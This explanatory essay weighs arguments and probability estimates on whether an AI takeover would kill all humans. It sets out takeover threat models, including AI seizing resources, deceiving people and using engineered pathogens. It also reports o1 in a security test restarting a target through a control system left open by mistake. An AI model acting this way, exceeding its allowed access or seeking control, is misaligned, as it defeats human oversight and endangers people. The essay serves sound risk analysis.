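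The next step in the argument is that almost any set of goals is better served by more matter and energy. An AI might have a hundred wants, most of them easy to satisfy, but if even one can always be satisfied slightly better with more energy, the AI has a reason to collect all the energy it can. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a more easygoing AI would be poor at hard problems like curing cancer, so its developers would replace it with a more persistent one.

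His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1 model in a 2024 security exercise. o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had stopped that computer from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the computer that output the text. Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do this, but training had rewarded it for solving difficult problems, and looking for another way in is part of solving them.

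A superintelligence could then take what it wanted. This nearly follows from the definition, since such a system would be better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI of human ability could do the same in large enough numbers. It compares this to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, who set out to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

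In the last step, humans lose their habitat. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground as material for machines. Leaving the planet alone would slow the AI down, and the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach with every delay. Even if the AI moved into space first, it would probably surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would block Earth's sunlight. It could leave a gap for the light, but the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and heat from the collectors would overheat the planet unless the AI directed that heat elsewhere.

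None of this requires hatred. Most people have nothing against the nearest anthill, and they still don't put out sugar for it.

### Why being cheap or useful would not save people

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth merely because it could easily do without the sunlight that falls here, which is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it, since he would also need a reason to want to.

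Yudkowsky uses the analogy to argue that the size of the solar system matters only if an AI already cares about people, not that the rich are never generous. Keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight that already falls on Earth, so an AI that wanted people alive could manage it without the rest of the solar system. A larger solar system would give an AI that didn't want them alive no more reason to spare them.

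Some optimists expect people to support themselves by trading with a superintelligence. They rely on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

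But Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading. It assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, so it doesn't consider the option of seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Trade would protect people only if they could produce more of what the AI wants from their sunlight and land than the AI could. Yudkowsky thinks that would be very surprising, and it's hard to disagree if the AI is better at everything and can take the land safely.

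### Why slight concern might not be enough

A better hope is that an AI trained on human writing would care about people a little, which might be enough if keeping them alive takes so few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference, but even if it had millions of preferences and one of them was for "free people getting what they want", they would still expect the result to be bad.

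One reason is that preferences interact. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they would probably get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it first. Another reason is that keeping people alive takes a lot of resources and is an awkward way to satisfy most preferences, even those involving something human-like. Soares wrote a parable in which an AI learns some abstract drives from human data, burns all the humans as fuel, and satisfies its drives by filling galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. The puppets are vaguely human in shape, and no two of their utterances are alike.

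Even a preference for real people could go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares offer seven illustrations, which they don't intend as predictions:

- The AI grants every wish, and somebody soon wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It separates people from one another and grants them limited wishes, with which most of them ruin their minds or their lives.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's cruel desires along with their kind ones.
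- It enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but steers them towards its own odd tastes.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and makes a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It scans everyone's brain and leaves the copies in a simulation, where the first to master it become dictators until the stars burn out.

These scenarios are good reasons to fear an AI that only roughly shares our values, but weaker reasons to expect extinction, because biological people apparently survive in four of the seven. Of the other three, the wish for destruction kills everyone, the nematode paradise probably has no room for us, and the simulation counts as survival only if uploads are human. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that humans *flourish* in only a small share of possible futures. People survive in a larger share, though sometimes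 miserably, so an argument that AI won't lead to a flourishing future doesn't show that it will lead to extinction.

### Being kept, stored or sold

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss several ways an AI might keep people for its own purposes. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* responds to the hope that AI will treat humans as its parents. It argues that adult offspring care for their parents in only a few species, and that humans do so because of particular facts about our ancestors, such as long childhoods and grandparents who helped raise children, which are not part of AI's history. If AI did acquire some version of family feeling, Yudkowsky and Soares think it might freeze people, keep them alive against their will, or let a last generation live in modest comfort but prevent it from having children. The last of these would lead to human extinction without the AI killing anyone.

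Even an AI that valued people as historical relics would not need to keep anyone alive, because it could preserve brains in amber or store a record of where each atom used to be. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* offers as its most plausible survival story one in which the AI keeps digital records of the people it has killed. Its probes eventually meet distant aliens with a superintelligence of their own, and the aliens buy a copy and run the people in a kind of zoo, which leaves it debatable whether everyone died.

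They don't consider this a happy ending, and it is surely not what most people mean when they ask whether humanity will survive. But it makes their prediction slightly weaker than the book's title. They write that they "mostly expect" a superintelligence just to kill us, "but only mostly".

### Why remote groups would not be safe

People live on remote islands, in deserts and in the Arctic, and some of them could probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One participant in the 2022 tournament said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. An AI might not bother to hunt for scattered survivors who posed no threat to it.

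*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the volunteer-run site AISafety.info, argues that people in remote places would still face the side effects of what the AI did after taking over. A superintelligence with uncontested control would be more like a new industrial civilisation than a bomb or a virus, and could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius, and a virus eventually meets people who are immune or whom it can't reach, but neither has a goal that would lead it to look for a way around those limits.

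Growth of this kind can overtake a refuge suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI's factories cover a thousandth of the Earth's land and double in area every year. After seven years they cover about 13% of the land, and people in a remote valley may still feel safe, but three years later the factories cover all of it. Hiding would not help, because the AI could build on the valley without knowing that anyone lived there.

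The AI might also have a reason to look for people. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than protecting everything it builds from such a rival. This reason applies much more strongly to a city full of engineers than to a fishing village, so the argument that the most isolated groups would die rests on the AI destroying their habitat.

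If the argument is right, a backup population gains some time at most. But AISafety.info lists conditions for its conclusion: the AI must win, people must not stop it partway, and it must neither care about them even slightly nor have made a deal to spare them. If any of these fails, remote groups might still matter.

### How everyone could die without an AI that intends it

Yudkowsky and Soares usually describe a single AI with strange goals, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) shows that AI could also lead to omnicide in other ways. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort it by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals,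 or AI itself. With the unintended case, that makes five categories, and every possible omnicide involving AI falls into at least one.

The story for the unintended case involves no takeover. Robots become cheap and skilled, people grow fond of them, and some countries give them legal rights. The robots soon do nearly all the work and become the main customers, so the economy no longer depends on human buyers. In one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure than to grow food. People protest, but by then they have little money and few votes, and most of them starve.

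This is the same loss of habitat that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but competition causes it rather than one system's plan. Giving each AI decent goals might not prevent it, because no single decision to sell a field has to be malicious. But it would happen over years and in public, so people would have many chances to stop it before they lost their political power.

The intentional stories include automated armies that escalate a war beyond anyone's control, companies that fight governments with biological weapons, and terrorists who want to wipe out humanity. Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of them is. Their definition doesn't require extinction, and most of the stories don't clearly end in it. "Almost all" humans die in the war between states, "most" die in the war between companies and governments, and the terrorists kill "most or all". Only the story of intent by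 AI clearly leaves no survivors, and it shows how surviving a takeover may only postpone extinction. People who side with the AI live pleasantly under its rule until robots can run the economy alone, and then the AI harvests every living thing for materials and fuel.

### What a figure above 90% requires

The book's claim already assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Extinction through takeover then requires that the superintelligence has the wrong goals, that it takes control, and that nobody survives in the end. The chance of all three is above 90% only if the three individual chances, each given the steps before it, average about 97% or more.

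| Wrong goals | Takes control | Nobody survives | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 60% | 97% | 97% | 56% |
| 97% | 97% | 25% | 24% |

The only figure here that isn't invented is the 25%, which is Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction given takeover.

*IABIED Book Review* identifies the first column as the main point of dispute. It compares Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence to a lottery ticket holder's, who can be almost sure of losing without knowing which number will win. Goals that suit humans are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so an AI probably won't have them. But this reasoning works only if training picks goals more or less at random.

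Critics point out that the same reasoning once seemed to show that large neural networks couldn't work. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and nearly all of them predict new points terribly, yet trained networks usually predict well because training strongly favours some solutions over others. It might favour human values too, since human writing is full of them. Critics also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution could shape the brain only through the genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They add that today's chatbots mostly behave well.

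Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because many different goals could produce that behaviour while the AI is weak. CoinRun shows that this can happen, but not that it nearly always does, and counting possible goals can't show that either. A figure of 97% for the first column needs evidence about which goals training favours in very capable systems, and nobody has much of it. The reviewer finds the book's case somewhat stronger than the critics' but is far less than 97% sure.

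*The IABIED statement is not literally true* offers a possible counterexample to the same column. Suppose developers use roughly current methods to make an AI about as clever and as decent as a good human colleague. No single copy could take over the world, so they can test and correct it safely. They then run billions of copies at a hundred times human speed, replace each copy before it can drift, and have new copies watch the older ones. The group would soon outdo humanity in science, business and war, so it would count as a superintelligence by the book's definition, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

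One commenter replied that this is like objecting to a warning about nuclear war on the grounds that every country might fire its missiles into the sea. Others doubted that the copies would stay decent, since today's chatbots drift into very strange conversations when they talk to one another for long enough. The essay concedes that companies probably won't build superintelligence this way. Its argument therefore refutes the statement only if "if anyone builds it" means building it by any possible method, and it barely affects a forecast of what companies will do. But it shows that the forecast depends on how carefully companies proceed as well as on how hard the technical problem is.

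*IABIED Book Review* simply assumes the claim in the last column, that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Estimates of human survival depend on this assumption as much as on the difficulty of training. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the supplement's overview of this part of the argument, bases it on two claims, that people are almost never the most efficient means to an end and that AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The first is convincing. To support a figure above 90%, the second has to be true in nearly every case and cover crude and distorted kinds of caring as well as the kind people would want. If a fifth of takeovers ended with people alive in one of the unpleasant worlds that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the chance of extinction by takeover could not exceed 80%, even if the earlier steps were certain.

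## The view that an AI takeover would probably leave survivors

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction given an AI takeover, so he expects about three in four takeovers to leave some people alive. He gave his reasons in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. But he puts a number on almost every step of his argument, so readers can see which steps matter most.

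Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of its industrial growth. But he thinks an AI is more likely to have such a reason than they do. He argues that keeping people alive would take so few resources that a very slight reason could be enough.

### What it would cost to spare people

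The main drawback for the AI of keeping people alive would be a delay to its industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that every delay puts more galaxies out of reach, but the loss is a tiny share of the total. Because space is expanding, a probe that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away, even if it travels at almost the speed of light. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of reachable space lost each year is about

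3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

That is about three galaxies a year out of roughly 16 billion. A month's delay would lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 66 billion. Greenblatt's own estimate, well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, is consistent with a delay of either length.

To keep people's bodies alive with the least loss of resources, the AI would build at full speed until it had enough factories to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then carry on. The people in the shelters would survive even if it then boiled the oceans. Leaving the Earth habitable would delay the AI more, because it would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt puts that delay at under three years and probably under one, and even in three years the AI would lose only about half a billionth of the reachable galaxies. Keeping people only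 as uploads might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. Once the AI had spread, giving the survivors a whole star would take far less from it than the first month's delay had.

### Why an AI might pay

An AI wouldn't necessarily keep people alive just because doing so would take a small share of its resources, as Yudkowsky's example of Arnault's fortune shows. Greenblatt thinks an AI could have reason to do it, either because of its own preferences or through trade with others who care about people.

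Paul Christiano made the case for the first in 2023, in replies to Soares. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than that on many minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He also thought that humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI's preferences will probably be similarly mixed, and developers train it to imitate and please people. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that such a system would be a million times less kind than we are.

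Christiano's evidence comes from a single species, humans, and humans kill huge numbers of animals for much less than a galaxy's worth of resources. He also accepted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. But his argument requires only that a trace of concern survive training, and he could not see how anyone could rule that out.

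Trade is the stranger of the two reasons. In the simplest version, an AI spreading through space expects to meet aliens who care about humans and would give it something in return if humans are alive. In a second version, called acausal trade, the two sides never meet or exchange messages, and each only has to predict the other accurately. Suppose humans in some unreachable part of the universe have built an AI that shares their goals, and they want humans elsewhere to live. They can work out roughly what a hostile AI would want, say paperclips, and decide to make some if AIs like that spare their humans. The hostile AI can work out that such people probably exist. It then has a reason to spare its own humans, because doing so leads to more paperclips, even though it will never see them.

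An AI that has just taken over might also spare people because it can't be sure that its world is real. Someone may be running a simulation to see how it treats people, and may reward it for treating them well.

Greenblatt gives trade more weight than kindness, at a rough 60% to 40%. (An AI might also keep some people because they could help it recover from a disaster.)

### How the estimate fits together

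Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and the takeover is the cause. He counts it as a death to upload someone who didn't agree to it and wouldn't accept it on reflection, or to drastically alter someone's mind without informed consent. People who choose to upload still count as alive, and it isn't extinction if people freely decide to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman.

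The 300-year window covers some slow extinctions. The childless last generation that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would die out in little over a century if people lived no longer than they do now. A population that dwindled for 500 years under AI rule before dying out would fall outside the window.

Greenblatt first estimates the risk from industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems are at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that this is enough to protect people from industrial growth. Multiplying the two gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then makes two small adjustments in humanity's favour. One is for the 30% chance he gives that the motivation is large, which he defines as more than one part in a thousand. The other is for the possibility that the AI systems don't want to grow fast. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial growth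 kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He doesn't show how he got the 15%. It equals the chance that the AI systems have no motivation to spare people, and he expects everyone to die in that case, so the two figures are probably connected. The other ten points would then come mostly from cases in which an AI cares slightly but most people die anyway.

He adds two smaller risks of extinction. An AI might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training that it developed odd preferences about them. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone. The takeover might also be violent. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

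| Route | Chance of extinction | Chance that some people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 85% |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 96% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 95% |
| All three combined | 22% | 78% |

The last row comes from multiplying the three chances of survival (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78). Adding the three risks instead gives 24%. Greenblatt says "~25%", which is close enough for such rough guesses.

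He estimates that takeovers that don't end in extinction kill about 35% of people on average. The expected death toll is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51% of everyone alive, which would be about four billion people today. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity dies in a typical takeover.

Christiano had reached a similar answer in 2023. He estimated a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI, implying that about half of takeovers would do so. He estimated a further 9% chance that most people would die in the same period for other reasons, such as war or terrorism with more destructive weapons. Greenblatt's figures exclude those deaths because they are conditional on a takeover. Christiano warned that his estimates changed from day to day and were precise to only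 about half a significant figure.

Combined with Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover within ten years, Greenblatt's figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, about a 26% chance of a takeover that leaves survivors (0.35 × 0.75), and an expected death toll from takeovers in that period of about 17% of humanity (0.35 × 0.5).

The ten-year limit applies only to the takeover. Greenblatt imagines that most of the deaths would come within a few years of it, but that full extinction might take much longer. The chance of extinction by this route within those ten years is therefore lower than 9%, perhaps much lower.

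### When slight motivation would fail

Greenblatt estimates a 20% chance that an AI has some motivation to spare people but they die anyway. He describes three ways this could happen.

A month's delay is a tiny loss only for an AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as about next year, and the AI might be more impatient than that. Greenblatt thinks slight motivation to save people could fail if the delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it wants. An AI that discounted the future by just 1% a year would lose about 0.08% by waiting a month, roughly 800 times his threshold. It would need something close to what he calls large motivation to save people. He adds that an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make a deal with humans instead, so impatient AIs should be behind fewer of the takeovers.

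Several AI systems might also be competing. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rivals each double their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to put people in shelters, it ends up half the size of the other. The pause would barely reduce what the two eventually have between them, but the one that paused might lose the contest. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so people would be in danger mainly if the AI systems couldn't make or enforce such an agreement. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI simply not caring about people at all.

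Finally, the AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing goals that need very few resources and are unrelated to their main work, even when they sincerely hold those goals. Greenblatt finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in the same way.

A 20% chance for all three together looks low, mainly because the patience required is so extreme. But the result is more sensitive to the 85%, and most of Greenblatt's critics have focused on that figure.

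### Caring by share or by amount

When *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, a long debate followed. One critic argued that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about something with spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they want variety. In the same way, an AI might prefer that people live and still let them die, because a quarter of a galaxy is worth more to it.

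Another commenter invented an example to illustrate that even slight concern might save people, but it also shows how large this problem could be. In the example, an AI loses one point for each person killed and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. If it killed all eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. That is far more than the solar system is worth to the AI, so it wouldn't kill everyone just to use the Sun. But a year's delay would lose it about three galaxies, and a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars. The AI would therefore wait only about 14 minutes to save everyone. It would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person at more than about three stars.

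Greenblatt replied that he had meant the other kind of caring, where an agent will give up a billionth of what it has no matter how much that billionth would buy. He thinks humans often care this way. Even people who usually judge actions by their total consequences wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic answered that it was "absolutely bonkers" to expect the same of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored such large amounts would be worse at many other things.

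Greenblatt's example shows that some intelligent minds care about the share of resources that goes to each thing they value, but not that training tends to produce such minds. Nobody has tested this on anything like the relevant scale. His 85% therefore has to account for uncertainty about both whether the AI would prefer people to live and whether that preference would still protect them when the AI could use the resources of a universe full of stars.

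The same critic also objected that if weak preferences can decide what happens to the Earth, weak harmful ones can too. An AI with a slight preference for maximising the Earth's economy or restoring its ecosystems could kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt had already allowed for active motives of this kind, and he pointed out that an AI could do almost anything to the planet and still keep people alive somewhere else.

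### Doubts about the 85%

The last commenter on the Redwood Research version of the notes accepted the argument's general structure but gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. The commenter put about 1% on the AI's own preferences, reasoning that giving an AI real concern for humans would take so much success at alignment that a takeover would probably not have happened. If the AI did end up with some trace of human-related goals, the commenter thought the likely result was crude simulated people who praise it all day. Acausal trade with humans elsewhere got another 1%, because they would be too rare to offer much. The commenter gave trade with aliens 5–10%, but no higher, because the aliens would have to care about humans in particular and not be satisfied with a trillion happy beings of some other kind.

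Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that superintelligence would be callously indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. He has an imaginary optimist object that humans and today's language models both suggest otherwise, which is close to Christiano's argument. Other critics worry that if AI systems compete and build their own successors for many generations after the first takeover, a preference that brings no advantage may gradually disappear.

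Disagreement over this number accounts for nearly all of the gap between Greenblatt and the people who expect everyone to die. The table below assumes that an AI with no reason to spare people kills everyone, as Greenblatt expects, and that his two smaller risks stay the same.

| Assumption | Chance of some reason to spare people | Chance of extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's kindness and trade together | 85% | 22% |
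| Kindness alone, at his higher figure | 50% | 54% |
| Kindness alone, at his lower figure | 35% | 68% |
| The commenter's estimate | 10–15% | 86–91% |

The middle rows use figures that Greenblatt gave during the debate. In one reply he put the chance that an AI's kindness would be enough by itself at roughly 50%, which he later edited to more than 50%. In another he put it at 35%. So anyone who accepts his views on kindness but gives no weight to trade should probably think extinction is the more likely result of a takeover.

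Trade is also the part of the argument with the least evidence. Greenblatt put the chance that trade would supply enough motivation at 75%, but only if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers it more for something else. If those conditions hold and kindness is independent of trade, the 35% for kindness and 75% for trade combine to 84%, almost exactly his original figure. However, he agreed that the two are correlated. For example, if humans who thought carefully about it turned out not to care about saving other humans, both AI kindness and offers to trade for human survival would be less likely.

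The buyers' preferences are also unclear. Some might offer more for a perfect frozen copy of humanity than for a living population that had spent a million years in a shelter. Others might be collectors with no interest in what humans prefer. Stored brain scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers, so an AI that didn't yet know who the buyers were might scan everyone and wait. Soares has said he expects most such deals to involve something most people would call death. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as killing them. He also argues that scanning people would give the AI little advantage over keeping them alive, because the main drawback of both is the delay while it gathers everyone up.

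Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the debate. He raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people from about 25% to 35%, and the chance that it leads to something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his estimates of the other two risks stay the same, the chance of extinction given takeover rises from 22% to 32%. If the chance of takeover is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, the chance of extinction from a takeover would then be about 11% instead of 9%.

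### Deaths in the struggle for power

These arguments concern an AI that has already taken over, but several critics think more people would die during the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and a rival AI. It could end them all at once with an engineered virus if it had enough robots to do without people. Another critic suggested that an AI might trick countries into a nuclear war and rebuild afterward.

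Greenblatt replies that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population, often because bloodshed would make them more likely to fail. An AI that gained control gradually would face the same risk, since mass killing early on would provoke a response. Once it had enough control to kill safely, it would no longer need to. He guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people. His critics noticed a weakness in the comparison with coups, which is that people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI may need neither. He accepts that the risk is higher with many rogue AI systems in different situations, since only one of them has to find mass killing useful.

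Levin, another LessWrong contributor, argued in 2026 that outcomes would mostly be extreme, with either few deaths or almost no survivors. Levin doubts that billions of people would die passively as an AI's factories spread. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, after which the death rate can jump more than tenfold. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board.

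Levin also questions whether the AI would be rational enough to weigh people's lives against fractions of a galaxy. When today's systems defy people, it is mostly because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A much more powerful system in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

Levin's estimates cover superintelligence in general, whether or not there is a takeover:

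| Result | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction live in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin says this means about 89% of people die on average if there is a takeover. That figure follows if the last two rows are the takeovers and half of humanity dies, on average, in the middle row ((29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%). About 78% of takeovers would then end in the last row, compared with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction.

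The two figures are not quite comparable, because Levin's last row covers both extinction and cases with some survivors, and Levin doesn't say how the 29% divides between them. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even a small fraction of that could be a large group.

Levin's argument about resistance is strongest against Greenblatt's cases in which an AI cares slightly about people but still lets most of them die. An AI that could move everyone into shelters within a month would presumably have little to fear from them, and one that couldn't would have less reason to tolerate resistance. If such cases are rare, though, it isn't obvious that all of their probability should shift to extinction, since some could shift to takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. Greenblatt's average of 51% also doesn't require many outcomes near the middle, because about half of it already comes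 from cases in which everyone dies.

### What the survivors would have

Greenblatt's survivors would not govern themselves in any way that could threaten the AI. How well they lived would depend on how much the AI cared about them or what its trading partners had bargained for. An AI with very little motivation to help them might give them only a shelter on a ruined planet. One with slightly more might preserve the Earth, and an AI that had finished expanding could spare them a star.

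Greenblatt says that few people's decisions should depend on whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers, but less convincing for people who mainly want to know whether they and their children would live.

Uploading makes survivors even harder to count. One commenter thought that many people, particularly religious people who expect their souls to live on, would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to aliens. Another imagined an AI that destroys the Earth and offers everyone a choice between a cramped shelter and a life a thousand times better as an upload. Most people might well choose the upload, but their consent would be doubtful because the AI had arranged the choice. If Greenblatt accepted their consent as genuine,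 he would count no deaths, even though humanity would be extinct under the biological species concept once the last person left the shelter.

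## The view that humanity will most likely survive

Greenblatt's 25% applies only if a takeover happens. Many optimists doubt that one will happen, because several safeguards would have to fail first. They also doubt that even a hostile AI could kill everyone, and some are reassured by how slowly species normally die out. The safeguards argument applies to takeover as well as extinction, but the difficulty of killing everyone is a reason to doubt only extinction, so someone can accept that argument and still expect billions of deaths.

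People can think humanity will probably survive without thinking the risk is tiny. Hinton's estimate made headlines as a warning, but a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades leaves an 80–90% chance that it doesn't.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, points out that this is a very demanding threshold. An event that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million people, nearly as many as live in Germany. An event would have to kill more than 99.9999% to leave fewer than 5,000.

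Many of the forecasting teams that gave low estimates of extinction risk considered who the last survivors would be. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Another argued that only some of humanity could threaten an AI's plans, so the AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in remote Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A third team expected people to fight back. It argued that a hostile AI would need mines, chip factories and robots, and that several nuclear-armed states would try to destroy them.

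Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill remote people without looking for them. One of their examples was an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive is only a secondary reason for the superforecasters' low median of 0.38%. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and their median rose only to 1%. *The Extinction Tournament* infers that they expected AI to be much more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. People might win a war against it, it might help terrorists start a disaster but be unable to kill everyone who was left, or it might win and let the survivors live.

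The 1% is still not an estimate for superintelligence, because the follow-up question defined general intelligence as AI that could cheaply replace human workers, or that changed the economy about as much. A forecaster could answer with capable software workers in mind and never consider a system that outclasses humanity at strategy and engineering. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, found that many of the others suspected AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed.

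### RAND's test of the argument

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the question in more detail in 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could do so by exploiting nuclear war, disease or climate change.

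The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But his team judged that a deliberate attack could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to kill them some other way.

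Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. The team found that deliberately releasing large amounts of far more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction in any of these ways. It would need to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human support, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed.

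The study supports a more modest claim than people suggest when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as a refutation of extinction risk. Two of the three threats turned out to have a version that could kill everyone. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He gives no probability, and he calls the idea that AI could kill everyone "not absurd".

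The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI that had won control with so few deaths could take its time over any further killing and would no longer need to hide. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three dangers that people already know about. One reader reasonably replied that critics who say this should describe at least one other danger.

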